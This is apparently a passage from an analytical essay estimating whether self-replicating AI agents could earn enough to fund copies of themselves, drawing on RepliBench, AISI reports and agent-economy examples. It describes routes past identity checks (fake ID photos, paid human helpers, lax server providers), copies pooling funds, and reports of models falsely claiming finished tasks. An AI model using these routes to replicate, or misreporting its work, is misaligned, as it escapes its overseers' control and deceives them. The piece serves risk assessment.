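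Qu and colleagues' best evidence that an agent could make a profit is one that, according to its builder, wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day before costs. They also cite the model MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day. No one has shown that one system can match both figures, but if one did, it would have about $5 a day left and would need about three weeks to save $100 for a copy. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which even leading agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, though newer models may do much better.

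Some agents have made money from cryptocurrency speculation. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a 2025 BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, where an agent may produce two children once the market value of its own cryptocurrency token passes a threshold. If each agent can do this once, R is twice the share of agents that reach the threshold, so more than half of them would have to succeed for the population to grow. These agents also depend heavily on people, who buy the tokens and vote on what the children will be like.

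Income of this kind is extremely uneven, which makes R hard to estimate. Suppose one copy in 1,000 earns enough to pay for 2,000 more, and the rest earn nothing. R is then 2, but in the branching model a single release has less than a 0.1% chance of starting a line of copies that lasts. We would then learn almost nothing about R from seven agents that all lost money. They are better evidence about ordinary work, where incomes vary much less.

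### Identity checks and RepliBench

An agent has to open an account before it can rent a server, and many financial and computing companies ask customers to prove who they are. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes such a check. Its other tasks range from signing up for a simulated Amazon cloud account to managing a network of machines.

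The models were good at navigating computing providers' websites, choosing a suitable machine and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph of a person with a matching fake ID. AISI expected this to change, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet it. In the formula, repeated failures raise s. If each attempt to open an account costs $10 and 7% succeed, an account costs about $143 on average. An agent that is caught stealing weights may not get a second attempt.

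AISI also saw behaviour that could make the scores too low. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they had not started.

The latest published scores appear to be in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The rise in success from 5% to 60% covers only 11 of the 20 evaluations. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computers and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them.

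That ordering is probably out of date. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, usually managed to install a working copy. A high score for obtaining money also doesn't mean that an agent can make a profit, since a task such as creating a Bitcoin wallet doesn't require customers. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that success on them may not carry over to real conditions. The tests are more useful for ruling replication out, because a model that can't open an account, copy itself or keep a server probably can't sustain a population. A model that can do all three may still run out of money.

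Identity checks also work only where companies carry them out. SporeStack, the company whose market Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated, rents servers for Bitcoin and advertises that customers don't need an email address. If large cloud companies checked everyone, agents would move to smaller companies like SporeStack, where they might pay more or find fewer machines with GPUs. In that case, the checks would raise c or limit supply but wouldn't stop the agents completely.

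### Helpers, shared wallets and sudden changes

The formula assumes each copy works alone, but an agent can hire people. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a platform on which agents pay people to do physical tasks. Someone with a genuine passport could open an account for an agent, so the agent could get past the identity check by paying a fee. In the original example, a $50 fee would lower R from 2 to 1.3, and a $100 fee would lower it to 1. The fee would probably rise if helpers were legally responsible for the accounts they opened.

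Human backers could also keep a population going when R is below 1. For example, a criminal group with income from a botnet could keep starting copies that lose money if it had another use for them. These copies would be introductions from outside, like the TV boxes that were already infected when they left the factory.

Copies can help each other too. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet, a server about to expire sent its remaining money to the richest one still running. Passing on savings this way could bring R back up from 1.5 to 2 in the 20-day example. A group might also take on jobs that are too big for one copy, and R would then rise with the size of the population, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. But if all copies shared a single wallet, anyone who froze or stole its contents could bankrupt the whole population in a day.

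An agent's ability to fund copies of itself can also change suddenly. Suppose a copy earns $28 a day and costs $30 a day to run, so it has no surplus and produces no copies. If the price of running the model halves and c falls to $15, R jumps to 2.6 even though the agent does the same work. People who had watched such agents fail for years would have had no warning. R might not stay that high, because the agent's customers could also buy the cheaper model, and many would stop paying $28 for work they could now do for $15.
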